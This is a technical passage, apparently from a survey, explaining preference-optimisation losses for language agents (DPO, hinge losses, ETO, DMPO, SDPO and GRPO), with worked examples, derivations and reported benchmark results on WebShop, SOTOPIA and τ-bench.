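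"Ranks wrongly" has a special meaning here because the margin measures change since the start of training. A pair can have a positive margin, and so a low weight, while the bad reply is still more probable than the good one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction. In the paper's example, the log-probability of the good reply starts 3 below that of the bad one, and training narrows the gap to 1. The bad reply is still 2.7 times as probable, but with β at 1 the pair's weight has already dropped to 0.12.

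With β at 0.1, the weight in that example would be 0.45, so the effect would be slight. The effect is stronger for longer replies because their log-probabilities add up over more tokens. If the good reply gains 0.2 per token on the bad one over 100 tokens, for a total of 20, the weight falls to 0.12 even with β at 0.1. Yuan and colleagues found that many pairs are at risk. On a standard preference dataset, even a reference model already trained on preferences gave the losing reply the higher probability in about 45 percent of pairs.

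*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with the ideal policy. When β is 5 in the liabilities example, the ideal policy still prefers the guess, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model outweighs the gain in reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO and reinforcement learning on preferences pursue different objectives in such cases. That seems too strong, since the derivation never requires the winning reply to be the more probable one, and both methods still have the same ideal policy. But they are right that the loss can fall while the model still prefers the losing reply.

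Both papers propose a fix. Yuan and colleagues treat the reference model as neutral on any pair where it preferred the bad reply, and report an average relative improvement of 41.2 percent over DPO on two benchmarks. Yang and colleagues require the good reply to gain an extra margin. Their method's win rate on one of the same benchmarks was 32.6 percent, compared with 28.9 percent for DPO. Both benchmarks test answers to single requests, so these results do not show whether either fix helps over a whole conversation.

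### The hinge loss and the role of the reference model

An older kind of loss sets a fixed target and stops when the model reaches it. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used this formula to train models to summarise forum posts:

loss = max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x)) − λ log π(y′ | x)

The first term is a *hinge loss* with a margin δ. It is zero once the log-probability of the good reply exceeds that of the bad one by δ. Until then, its gradient with respect to the difference in log-probabilities is constant, whereas the gradient in DPO shrinks gradually. The second term is ordinary supervised training on a target reply y′, weighted by λ, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The formula does not need a second copy of the model.

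Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the hinge term reaches zero only when the good reply is at least e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the bad one. For the liabilities pair, the term starts at 1 − log 0.2 + log 0.6 = 2.10. It falls to 1 when both replies have a probability of 0.4, and it would reach zero at about 0.58 for the question and 0.22 for the guess. In a test on 100 posts, raters chose the trained model's summary as the best of four in 73 percent of cases and the human-written summary in 13 percent.

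A developer can also apply the hinge to log-probabilities measured relative to the reference model, as in DPO. The hinge term then reaches zero when the ratio of the good reply's probability to the bad reply's is at least 2.7 times what it was under the reference model. The table shows the ratio needed for the hinge term to reach zero.

| Ratio of good to bad reply in the reference model | Required ratio without the reference | Required ratio with the reference |
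|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (the liabilities pair) | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 to 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 to 1 | 2.7 | 8.2 |

The required gap between the two replies is thus larger where the reference model already preferred the winner and smaller where it preferred the loser. Yang and colleagues show that DPO approaches a hinge loss of this kind as β grows, with the reference model's own gap as the target.

Sarangi and Sinha show why setting a higher target for pairs that are already in the right order can help when some verdicts are wrong by chance. Suppose the old model already makes the clarifying question eight times as probable as the guess, and one pair in ten has the guess wrongly marked as the winner. Under a plain hinge with a margin of 1, the nine correct pairs have already met their target and have no effect on training. The wrong pair still has an effect, and it lowers the ratio from 8 to 2.7,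 which leaves the agent worse than before. With the reference model in the formula, the correct pairs keep raising the ratio until it has grown by a factor of 2.7.

Whether the reference helps depends on how the old model ranks the replies. For single decisions, Sarangi and Sinha prove that the version with the reference does at least as well as the plain one if the old model gives more probability to replies that are more likely to succeed. If that ranking is exactly reversed, the plain version does at least as well. The liabilities agent is a mixed case because it gives the guess more probability than the question, but gives the vague answer no more than the question.

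### What the loss does not contain

The DPO loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios and has no separate term for the probability of the good reply. Suppose training changed the liabilities agent's probabilities to 0.1 for the question, 0.1 for the guess and 0.8 for the vague answer. The question's probability has halved and the guess's has fallen to a sixth of its old value, so the ratio of the first to the second has again tripled. The loss is 0.640, the same as in the worked example, but the success rate is 0.22 instead of 0.58. Real training can also lower the good reply's probability.

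*Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes two variants of DPO that add a term to keep the winner's probability from falling. One adds −α log π(y⁺ | x), which is supervised training on the winner with weight α. The other, DPOP, reduces the margin whenever the winner's probability drops below its value in the reference model. The second term of Zhao and colleagues' loss serves the same purpose if the target reply is the winner.

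The loss has no term for replies that appear in no pair. If every pair compares the guess with the vague answer, the loss will favour the guess. Pan and colleagues point out that it provides no signal to raise the probability of a better reply that is missing from the data.

The loss also uses only the tokens of the two replies and which reply was judged better, not the reason for the judgment. "Which year are you asking about?" asks for the missing fact, while "909 dollars" does not, but it is also longer, ends in a question mark and contains no figures. The gradient applies the same weight to the whole of both replies, so training can make any of these features more common. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on people's comparisons of summaries, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. Summaries from the version they selected averaged 41 words, compared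 with 24 before this training.

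## From one reply to a whole dialogue

The DPO loss compares two replies to the same context. But many dialogues go wrong over several turns, for example when an agent asks a good question and then misreads the answer. To compare whole dialogues, a developer first needs the probability of each dialogue, but the agent writes only some of the turns.

### Why the loss skips the user's and the tools' words

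Let hₜ be the history before the agent's action aₜ, meaning everything up to and including the observation oₜ. Given the opening request, the probability of a dialogue path is

π(a₁ | h₁) × P(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × P(o₃ | h₂, a₂) × …

The π factors come from the model, and the P factors come from the user and the tools. Training changes only the π factors. DPO needs the ratio between the path's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model π₀. The P factors are the same in both, so they cancel. What remains is a sum over the agent's turns of the log-ratios

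ℓₜ = log(π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ))

A language model computes a probability for any text, including the user's messages, so a developer can easily include those messages in the sum by mistake. Training then makes the user's side of successful dialogues more predictable to the model. The liabilities agent would learn to predict the user's answer "2018" without improving its own replies. Training software therefore masks the user's tokens, which means it leaves them out of the loss.

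*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of masking on agents that solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, average accuracy on two problem sets was 1.2 to 2.4 points higher when the loss ignored the code's output.

### The constants that need not cancel

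When DPO compares two single replies, the constant β log Z(x) in its derivation cancels because both replies follow the same context x. In a dialogue, each turn has its own context hₜ and therefore its own constant, β log Z(hₜ).

The two paths have the same histories and actions before the branching point, so those terms cancel. After it, one history may contain a clarifying question and the user's answer, while the other contains a wrong figure and a complaint. The constants for these histories generally differ. The paths may also have different numbers of constants, since each turn after the branching point adds one.

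A developer could instead treat the whole dialogue as one long reply to the opening request, which leaves a single constant that cancels. But the ideal policy would then make both good replies and cooperative users more frequent, and the agent can't control which users it gets.

Xiong and colleagues worked out the correct formula by starting at the last turn and moving backwards. Let V(h) be the value of a history, meaning the best average reward the agent can still obtain from there, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The reward of a path is then

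β × (sum of the log-ratios under the best policy) + V(h₁) + sum over turns of [V(hₜ₊₁) − expected V(hₜ₊₁)]

The term V(h₁) depends only on the opening, so it cancels between the two paths. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse off each message from the user or tool left the agent than expected after its action. When the history fully determines the message, as with the output of most code, the luck is zero. The loss can then be computed from the sum of log-ratios alone, even if the two paths differ in length.

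A person's reply is less predictable. Suppose nine in ten users answer the liabilities agent's question, and the agent then always succeeds, while one in ten gives up. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected value after the question is 0.9. The luck is +0.1 if the user answers and −0.9 if the user gives up. A loss without this term penalizes the agent's words as if they had caused the whole failure. The luck averages zero over many conversations, but its effect on the loss does not, because the loss passes each pair's margin through a curved function. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the loss is biased when the messages come from a person or another language model. They suggest training a second network to estimate V and correct for the luck, but leave this to future work.

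### ETO: adding up the whole dialogue

Exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), which Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Trial and Error*, uses the plain sum. Its margin is

m = β × (sum of ℓₜ over the winning dialogue − sum of ℓₜ over the losing dialogue)

and the loss is −log σ(m), as in ordinary DPO.

The agent first learns by SFT from successful expert paths. It then attempts every training task once. If an attempt and the expert's path earn different rewards, they form a pair, with the higher-reward path as the winner. After training on these pairs, the agent can repeat the cycle with new attempts.

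Song and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on three simulations: WebShop, an online store; ScienceWorld, a set of school science experiments; and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These agents exchange messages with a program rather than a person, so the luck term should matter less than in conversation. In WebShop, the average reward rose from 63.1 after SFT to 67.4, on a scale of 0 to 100. On unfamiliar kinds of task, it rose from 53.0 to 65.0 in ScienceWorld and from 67.2 to 72.4 in ALFWorld.

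With more rounds of training, performance fell, starting in the third round in WebShop and ScienceWorld and the second in ALFWorld. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a fixed set of tasks and expert paths. ETO also needed a competent starting model. The average reward in WebShop fell from 17.9 to 12.5 when ETO was applied directly to the original Llama model, with pairs drawn from the model's own attempts. Training on successes alone raised the average reward to 48.4, and adding ETO afterwards raised it to 51.2.

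### DMPO: constraining what the agent encounters

DMPO changes the penalty so that every turn has the same constant. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, base it on the *state-action occupancy measure* d(h, a), which records how often a policy reaches history h and then takes action a. Later turns count less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each turn. Ordinary DPO penalises changes in the agent's choices at a given history. DMPO penalises changes in d, and so also in how often the agent ends up in each situation. The ideal solution has a familiar form:

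d\*(h, a) = d₀(h, a) × exp(r(h, a) / β) / Z

Here d₀ is the reference model's occupancy measure. There is only one Z because d is a single distribution over all pairs of histories and actions. But a six-turn path still contributes six copies of log Z, while a three-turn path contributes three. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each path's discounted reward by the sum of its discount factors, so log Z appears exactly once on each side and cancels.

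The margin has the same form as ETO's, except that each ℓₜ has a weight. In a path with T agent turns, the weight of turn t is

w(t, T) = (γ^(t−1) − γ^T) / (1 − γ^T)

The first turn has a weight of 1 and later turns have smaller weights, because an early action affects how often the agent reaches every later history. The derivation produces a factor of γ^(t−1) that is missing from the formula printed in the paper. The paper's claim that DMPO becomes single-turn DPO as γ approaches zero is true only with this factor.

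A simpler normalisation divides by the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a language model's technical report, describes DPO on single responses that averages the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing it, so that a longer response does not get a larger margin merely for its length. For a 50-token response, its β of 5 is equivalent to a β of 0.1 on the sum. DMPO normalises by turns, so a long message still counts for more than a short one.

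The experiments used the expert's path as the winner and the agent's own path as the loser. In the noisy setting, the losing paths included repeated actions and meaningless words. Shi and colleagues found that DMPO did better than DPO in eight of ten comparisons, usually by less than 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. As the noisy losing paths grew longer, DPO's performance fell quickly while DMPO's held up. With the noisy paths removed, DMPO scored 0.701 in WebShop against 0.698 for ETO. In ScienceWorld it scored 0.724 against 0.685 on familiar tasks and 0.617 against 0.611 on unfamiliar ones. The normalisation seems most useful when the losing dialogues are long and noisy.

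### Good turns in failed dialogues

Neither loss identifies which turn caused a failure, a problem known as *credit assignment*. In ETO, the gradient raises the log-probability of every agent turn in the winning dialogue and lowers it for every agent turn in the losing one, weighting every turn by the same factor, β × σ(−m). In a losing dialogue, a good clarifying question therefore becomes less probable along with the misreading that followed it. If the liabilities agent guesses 2019 and happens to be right, training makes that guess more probable.

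These errors partly average out over many pairs. In the hundred liabilities conversations, the question opens 18 of the 50 successes and 2 of the 50 failures, while the guess opens 30 of each. If a developer pairs each success with a random failure, the success opens with the question and the failure with the guess in 21.6 percent of pairs (0.36 × 0.60). The reverse happens in 2.4 percent (0.60 × 0.04). Pairs that correctly favour the question are therefore nine times as common as pairs that favour the guess, so training on whole dialogues can work even if the developer doesn't know which turn was the mistake. It needs enough pairs, however, and longer dialogues contain more turns that are penalised despite having no mistake.

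Comparing single turns may help, but it requires reliable labels for those turns. Song and colleagues tried it in WebShop. They followed the expert's path up to some turn, let the agent choose the next action and judged that action by the final reward. With the same training settings as ETO, the average reward fell to 8.3, compared with 67.4 for whole dialogues. A lower learning rate and a higher β raised it to 62.8, still slightly below SFT. Song and colleagues suspect that the final reward didn't measure the quality of a single action accurately enough.

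Another option is to keep the whole dialogue but weight its turns unequally. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to turns whose words the reference model found improbable. In one failed path, the least probable turns were the tenth and eleventh, where the agent also went wrong. With a newer 7-billion-parameter model, adding these weights to DPO raised the score on familiar ScienceWorld tasks from 69.1 to 72.3. The other three scores changed by less than one point. Low probability is an imperfect sign of error, though. The liabilities agent makes its wrong guess with a probability of 0.6, so this method would probably give the mistake a low weight.

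Developers can also match similar steps in the two dialogues. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) matches steps by the action, the tool and the contents of the agent's memory, then applies a DPO comparison to each matched pair. This gives the loss many local comparisons, but the matched steps usually have different histories, so their constants may not cancel. Some steps may also have no counterpart. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phone apps, fills these gaps with placeholders and gives the placeholders less weight because they add noise.

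### SDPO: comparing segments of equal length

Segment-level direct preference optimization (SDPO) restricts the comparison to a few turns after a mistake. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, first locate an erroneous turn in a failed dialogue and then sample new continuations from just before it. From the best continuation they take the segment that made the difference, and from the failed dialogue a segment of the same length. If the segments start at agent turn e and each contain k agent turns, the margin is

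m = β × sum of (ℓₜ⁺ − ℓₜ⁻) for t from e to e + k − 1

where the plus and minus signs mark the winning and losing segments. The later turns stay out of the loss, as do the earlier ones, which the two dialogues share. The table shows the weight of each agent turn in a losing dialogue with five agent turns, if the mistake is in the second turn and the segment contains two.

| Loss | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
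|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| SDPO | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DMPO gives the most weight to the first turn, wherever the mistake is. SDPO puts all the weight on the chosen segment, so its success depends on finding the mistake. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a segment can still include a turn with no mistake or end before a later error.

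Ma and colleagues also argue that DMPO's derivation is faulty because it counts the discount γ twice, since the occupancy measure already contains it, and because it divides by length only to remove the constant, without proving that this is legitimate. The objection about length is reasonable. Dividing by length does make the constants cancel, but it replaces a dialogue's total reward with a weighted average, and DMPO's derivation includes no reason why the better dialogue should have the higher average. The objection about the discount is weaker. The factor γ^(t−1) is in both d\* and d₀, so it cancels in their ratio and the reward r contains no discount. Discounting later rewards when adding them up is then standard reinforcement learning.

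Shi and colleagues do not address this criticism in their paper, but they concede that no loss can optimise their objective exactly in every multi-turn task, and they call DMPO a good approximation. The difficulty is that each history contains all the earlier actions, so a policy cannot freely choose how often each history occurs, and the ideal d\* may be unattainable for any policy.

SDPO starts from the same formula for d\*, so this limitation applies to it too. Equal lengths remove the constant, but the next step of the derivation has a gap. The occupancy measure at each turn includes the probabilities of all the actions before it. Summing it over a segment of three agent turns should therefore weight the turns 3, 2 and 1, but SDPO weights them equally. Xiong and colleagues derive equal weights without requiring equal lengths, but their derivation holds only when the other side's messages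 are predictable from the history. None of the three losses therefore has an exact derivation for conversations with people, so the choice between them has to rest on experiments.

### The test on SOTOPIA

SOTOPIA is a simulation in which two agents play characters with private goals, such as the two sides of a negotiation. GPT-4o rates each agent from 0 to 10 on how well it achieves its goal and from −5 to 5 on its effect on the relationship. Ma and colleagues used these two of SOTOPIA's seven ratings because GPT-4o's scores on them closely match those of human judges.

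They first trained Llama 3.1 8B by SFT on conversations in which GPT-4-turbo played the agent. The resulting agent then talked with copies of itself and with GPT-4o in 310 other scenarios, each with eight pairs of characters. The pairs for SDPO came from these conversations:

1. Any dialogue with a goal score below 7 became a candidate loser.
2. GPT-4o picked out a turn that mattered for the goal and left room for improvement.
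3. The agent continued the conversation five times from just before that turn. The continuation with the highest goal score became the winner, with the relationship score as tie-breaker. If it beat the original on neither score, Ma and colleagues discarded the pair.
4. GPT-4o selected the segment of the winner that explained its higher score, and software cut a segment of equal length from the loser.

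This produced 1,019 pairs, and 89 percent of the segments were three turns long. Three turns probably means two agent replies with one partner reply between them, since the recorded lengths are odd and each segment begins and ends with the agent.

To check GPT-4o's work, three of the paper's authors independently reviewed 40 random pairs. On average, they judged its choice of erroneous turn correct in 27.3 pairs, ambiguous in 10.7 and wrong in 2.0. For its choice of segment, the figures were 25.0, 13.3 and 1.7. In the ambiguous cases, they mostly found the choice reasonable but could not say whether it was the best one. Clear mistakes were rare, but the reviewers could confirm GPT-4o's choices in only about two thirds of the pairs.

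The test used 90 new scenarios and three conversation partners. The average in the table covers the goal and relationship scores from conversations with all three partners.

| Training | Average | Goal, with a copy of itself | Goal, with GPT-4o | Goal, with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4-turbo's conversations | 5.16 | 7.81 | 7.53 | 7.18 |
| Further SFT on the winners | 5.17 | 7.76 | 7.65 | 7.18 |
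| Single-turn DPO | 5.34 | 7.95 | 7.80 | 7.32 |
| ETO | 5.45 | 8.29 | 8.02 | 7.38 |
| DMPO | 5.43 | 8.28 | 8.00 | 7.41 |
| SDPO | 5.63 | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.53 |

GPT-4o averaged 5.17 and GPT-4-turbo 5.32. Further SFT on SDPO's winning dialogues brought almost no gain over the first round of SFT. Single-turn DPO used only the first reply where SDPO's two dialogues differed. It widened the probability gap between good and bad replies at that turn but hardly changed it at later turns, which may explain why training on several turns worked better.

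SDPO's lead over ETO was largest when the agent talked with a copy of itself, so both speakers had been trained. With GPT-4o as the partner, the lead in goal score was only 0.11. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and report that the scores were stable. The order was similar with Mistral 7B, where SDPO's goal score with GPT-4o was 8.14, against 7.97 for DMPO and 7.94 for ETO. SDPO also led on SOTOPIA's harder scenarios, with an average of 4.44. Single-turn DPO came second with 4.23, ahead of ETO (4.20) and DMPO (4.11), so comparing more turns helped there only when the turns were well chosen.

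The main comparison changes both the data and the loss, because ETO and DMPO learned from winners sampled from the start of the conversation. Ma and colleagues also tested the loss separately by keeping SDPO's pairs but applying the loss to every turn from the mistake onwards. The agent's goal score in conversations with a copy of itself was then 8.19, compared with 8.56 when the loss covered only the selected segments. Leaving out the later turns therefore helped when the training conversations were the same.

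They also varied the segment lengths. In the table, "collapsed" means that the trained model could no longer hold a normal conversation.

| Length of losing segment | Length of winning segment | Goal, with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | Same | 8.56 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | Collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Collapsed |

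The experiment with unequal lengths cannot show whether the leftover constants or another effect of the longer losing segment caused the model to collapse. Ma and colleagues take the results as support for their theory that the constants do harm, but constants are left over whichever segment is longer, and the model collapsed only when the losing segment was longer. A longer losing segment also gives the loss more text to make improbable and a smaller amount of good text to keep the model's language stable, which could damage the model even if the constants were harmless.

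Training on higher-scoring winning continuations did not produce a better agent. Continuations written by GPT-4-turbo scored higher than the agent's own, but when the agent's partner was a copy of itself, training on them gave a goal score of 8.11, compared with 8.42 for training on the agent's own. The agent assigned much lower probability to GPT-4-turbo's winning segments than to its own losing ones, and Ma and colleagues suggest that this gap made the training less effective. Using more than one kind of partner helped. Training on conversations with GPT-4o alone gave 8.09, and adding the agent's conversations with itself raised the score to 8.56.

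All the contrastive methods made the agent talk more. Ma and colleagues argue that persuasion often takes more words. When they ended SDPO's conversations after ten turns, SDPO still did better than the other multi-turn methods. But GPT-4o could have given some conversations higher scores because they were longer.

GPT-4o also located the errors, chose the segments, served as a conversation partner and rated the final test. An agent trained on dialogues that GPT-4o rates highly has an advantage when GPT-4o is the judge, even if GPT-4o's ratings agreed with people's before the training. ETO and DMPO share some of this advantage because they also learned from pairs chosen by score, but only SDPO and single-turn DPO used GPT-4o to identify where a conversation went wrong.

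## Comparing groups of dialogues during reinforcement learning

Unlike DPO, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) doesn't require dialogues to be paired before the training step. The current model generates several dialogues from the same starting point, and training compares each one with the group average. Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 to train models on mathematics, and it became widely known through its use in training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Developers now use it for dialogue agents too, including those in *MIMESIS*.

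### The advantage formula

Suppose the model holds G dialogues on one task and they earn the rewards R₁ to R_G. The *advantage* of dialogue i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of the agent's words in a dialogue if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead.

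If 3 of 8 dialogues succeed, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29 and each failure gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. Suppose all eight dialogues are attempts at the liabilities question. Two successes opened by asking which year the user meant and one with a guess, while three failures opened with a guess and two with a vague answer. The advantages add up to +2.58 for asking about the year, −1.03 for guessing and −1.55 for answering vaguely. This group makes guessing less likely, although its true chance of success is exactly average. Other groups will make it more likely, and over many groups these errors cancel.

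When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on p, the share of successes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives them as √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure.

| Successes in a group of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Strength of the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
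| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore gets a large weight. The last column is the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update for a task equals the average gradient of the successes minus the average gradient of the failures, multiplied by the standard deviation.

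When every dialogue in a group succeeds, or every one fails, the model learns nothing about the task from that group. All rewards equal the mean, so all advantages are zero. Only the penalty for moving away from the reference model still affects the update, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out. In that paper's experiments, the model trained with GRPO showed no learning on 30 prompts but began to learn when the set grew to 1,000. The paper attributes the initial failure to the model soon behaving uniformly on most of the 30 prompts, but does not report how often this happened.

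Groups in which all the dialogues succeed or all fail are common. At a success rate of 0.5, this happens in less than 1 percent of groups of eight, but at 0.9 it happens in 43 percent. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* analyses published training records in which 44 percent of groups of eight would give no signal.

### GRPO as a contrastive loss

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO does the same thing as DPO with fresh data. Their argument starts from the general form of a reinforcement learning update, in which gᵢ is the gradient for dialogue i and b is a baseline subtracted from every reward:

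update = (1/G) × sum of (Rᵢ − b) × gᵢ

With n₊ successes and n₋ failures, whose average gradients are g₊ and g₋, this becomes

update = (1/G) × [n₊(1 − b) g₊ − n₋ b g₋]

GRPO sets b to the group's mean reward, n₊/G. Both coefficients inside the bracket then equal n₊n₋/G, so the update is proportional to g₊ − g₋. The DPO gradient has the same form, but it uses one good and one bad reply instead of the two averages.

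Wu and colleagues also use this form to explain why GRPO works without a precise estimate of the expected reward. Two dialogues by the same model on the same task have much in common, so their gradients share some of their random variation, and subtracting one from the other removes part of it. If both gradients vary equally, g₊ − g₋ is less noisy than g₊ alone only when their correlation exceeds 0.5. This may be harder to achieve in long dialogues, where two attempts can soon be about different things.

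Mroueh had reached the contrastive reading earlier and used it to work out where training leads. If each round finds the best policy under the penalty, the success rate after round n is

pₙ = σ(log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + 1 / (β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁))))

where p₀ is the reference model's success rate. (The formula leaves out a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero.) For a task with p₀ = 0.5 and β = 5, the success rate rises to 0.599 in the first round and settles at about 0.601. Mroueh proves that the end point is always above the reference model's success rate. The result is for single outputs that a program can check, without a user whose replies are beyond the policy's control.

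Wu and colleagues define "contrastive" broadly, as any loss whose gradient raises the probability of good examples and lowers that of bad ones, so reinforcement learning with almost any baseline between 0 and 1 would qualify. GRPO and DPO both change the probabilities in these directions, but they weight their examples differently.

### Groups of two

If learning depends on the contrast between success and failure, a group of two should be enough. One success and one failure get advantages of +1 and −1, and two equal results both get zero. Wu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using groups of 2 and groups of 16. On five mathematics benchmarks, groups of 2 reached 98.1 percent of the average performance of groups of 16, with 12.5 percent of the rollouts and 21 percent of the training time. Training curves were also similar for geometry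 problems with images and for programming. None of the tasks involved a conversation with a user.

The 98.1 percent figure includes performance the models already had before training. One 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 65.1 on the benchmark MATH-500 and reached 74.4 with groups of 2 and 76.0 with groups of 16. Its final score with groups of 2 was 98 percent of its score with groups of 16, but its improvement was only 85 percent as large.

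Other experiments favour larger groups. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) found that GRPO improved as groups grew, mainly because fewer groups were uniform, and *EBPO* (2026) reports that GRPO did clearly worse with groups of 8 than with larger ones. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) held the total number of responses fixed and measured how closely each update's direction matched the one estimated from a much larger sample. A group size of 16 was close to the best in every setting.

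The right group size depends on the difficulty of the task. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calculates that a group of about 10 gives nearly the full update of a very large group when half the attempts succeed, but a task with a 5 percent success rate needs about 70. Splitting the same number of attempts into pairs makes a rare success count for less, though no less likely to occur. A lone success gets +3.87 in a group of 16 but only +1 in a pair.

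### What remains different from DPO

GRPO has to use fresh dialogues, so it trains the model on the mistakes it is making now. DPO can use fresh dialogues too, as ACT does for one side of each pair, but it can also learn from a fixed collection.

The two methods also limit their updates differently. GRPO usually takes several small steps on each batch, and *clipping* limits how much each token's probability changes before the model generates new dialogues. With a typical limit of 20 percent, if a token starts with a probability of 0.20, GRPO stops raising it above 0.24 if the dialogue succeeded and stops lowering it below 0.16 if the dialogue failed. DPO has no fixed limit, but each pair affects the updates less as its margin grows.

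GRPO can also use graded rewards. For example, four dialogues with rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 get advantages of +1.21, +0.73, −0.73 and −1.21. DPO treats a pair with rewards of 1 and 0.8 the same as a pair with rewards of 1 and 0. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes the difference as learning from raw returns instead of pairwise preferences.

Another difference between DPO and GRPO follows from their formulas and matters for conversations with people. Chance differences in how helpful or patient users are bias the DPO loss. In GRPO, their effects largely cancel over many dialogues because the reward enters the update directly, apart from the division by the standard deviation.

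### Why one score misleads in a dialogue

GRPO gives every turn of a dialogue the same advantage. Attempts at a math problem all start from the same question, but dialogues share only their opening. By the third turn, the user in one dialogue may have named the year, while the user in another is complaining about a wrong figure. Comparing these third turns by the final outcome mixes up what the agent did with the situation it was in.

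Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the difference between a dialogue's reward and the average reward into three parts for any given turn:

- how much better or worse than average the situation already was before the turn
- how much the agent's action changed the expected reward
- how much luck and later actions changed it afterwards

Only the middle part measures the quality of the action. Suppose the liabilities agent has asked its question and the user has answered, so its chance of success is now 0.9, compared with an average of 0.5 at the start. The agent then reads the table carelessly, which lowers its chance to 0.7, but happens to find the right figure. The three parts are +0.4, −0.2 and +0.3, which add up to +0.5, so training rewards the careless reading.

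The first and last parts average out over enough dialogues, so plain GRPO can still train dialogue agents. But each turn receives more of this noise as dialogues get longer. Several methods from 2026 therefore add a score for each turn.

### Using the user's next message

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's reaction to a turn as evidence about that turn. Its method, FACA, treats everything the agent does between two user messages as one segment. The simulated user attaches a private label to each message, describing its own behaviour. Confirming, closing the conversation or supplying requested information scores +1. Asking for clarification, challenging the agent or changing the goal scores −1, and a vague message scores 0. FACA compares each score with those at the same position in the group's other dialogues and adds half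 the result to the usual advantage.

A group of dialogues that all have the same outcome can therefore still provide a training signal if the users reacted differently during the conversations. In training logs from these experiments, the final outcome alone gave no signal in 39 percent of groups for the 8-billion-parameter agent and 31 percent for the 14-billion-parameter agent.

The test covered nine sets of customer-service tasks from τ-bench and its successors, with three training runs per method. The average success rate rose from 34.7 percent with plain GRPO to 40.6 percent with FACA for the smaller agent, and from 42.5 to 52.7 percent for the larger one. Most of the gain came from two sets of telecom tasks, where users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened. On one of these sets, the larger agent's success rate rose from 26.3 to 83.6 percent. Its average over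 the other seven sets rose only from 43.7 to 44.0 percent, while the smaller agent's rose from 35.9 to 38.6 percent.

In a single-run comparison with the smaller agent, FACA beat plain GRPO only when it used the real reaction scores and matched each one to the right segment. It averaged 39.4, against 34.7 for GRPO, but fell to 33.9 when each reaction counted toward a neighbouring segment and 32.7 when the scores were random. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reactions help most when the user can see the result of what the agent just did. A shop customer often can't tell whether the agent changed the right record. Real customers don't label their own messages, so outside a simulation another model would have to infer the labels from the text.

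### Comparing turns in matching states

Two dialogues with free-text users almost never have identical histories, but they may reach the same stage of a task. In *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes hidden notes before each action about what the task requires, what information is missing and what its recent tool calls returned. Software reduces the notes to a short key. For a restaurant booking, the key records that the agent knows the area and the party size, but omits the actual area and number of people. Turns with the same key form a group if they come from at least three dialogues. The method, STAGPO, compares each turn's later success with the group's average, with a small preference for finishing sooner, and adds the result to the ordinary advantage.

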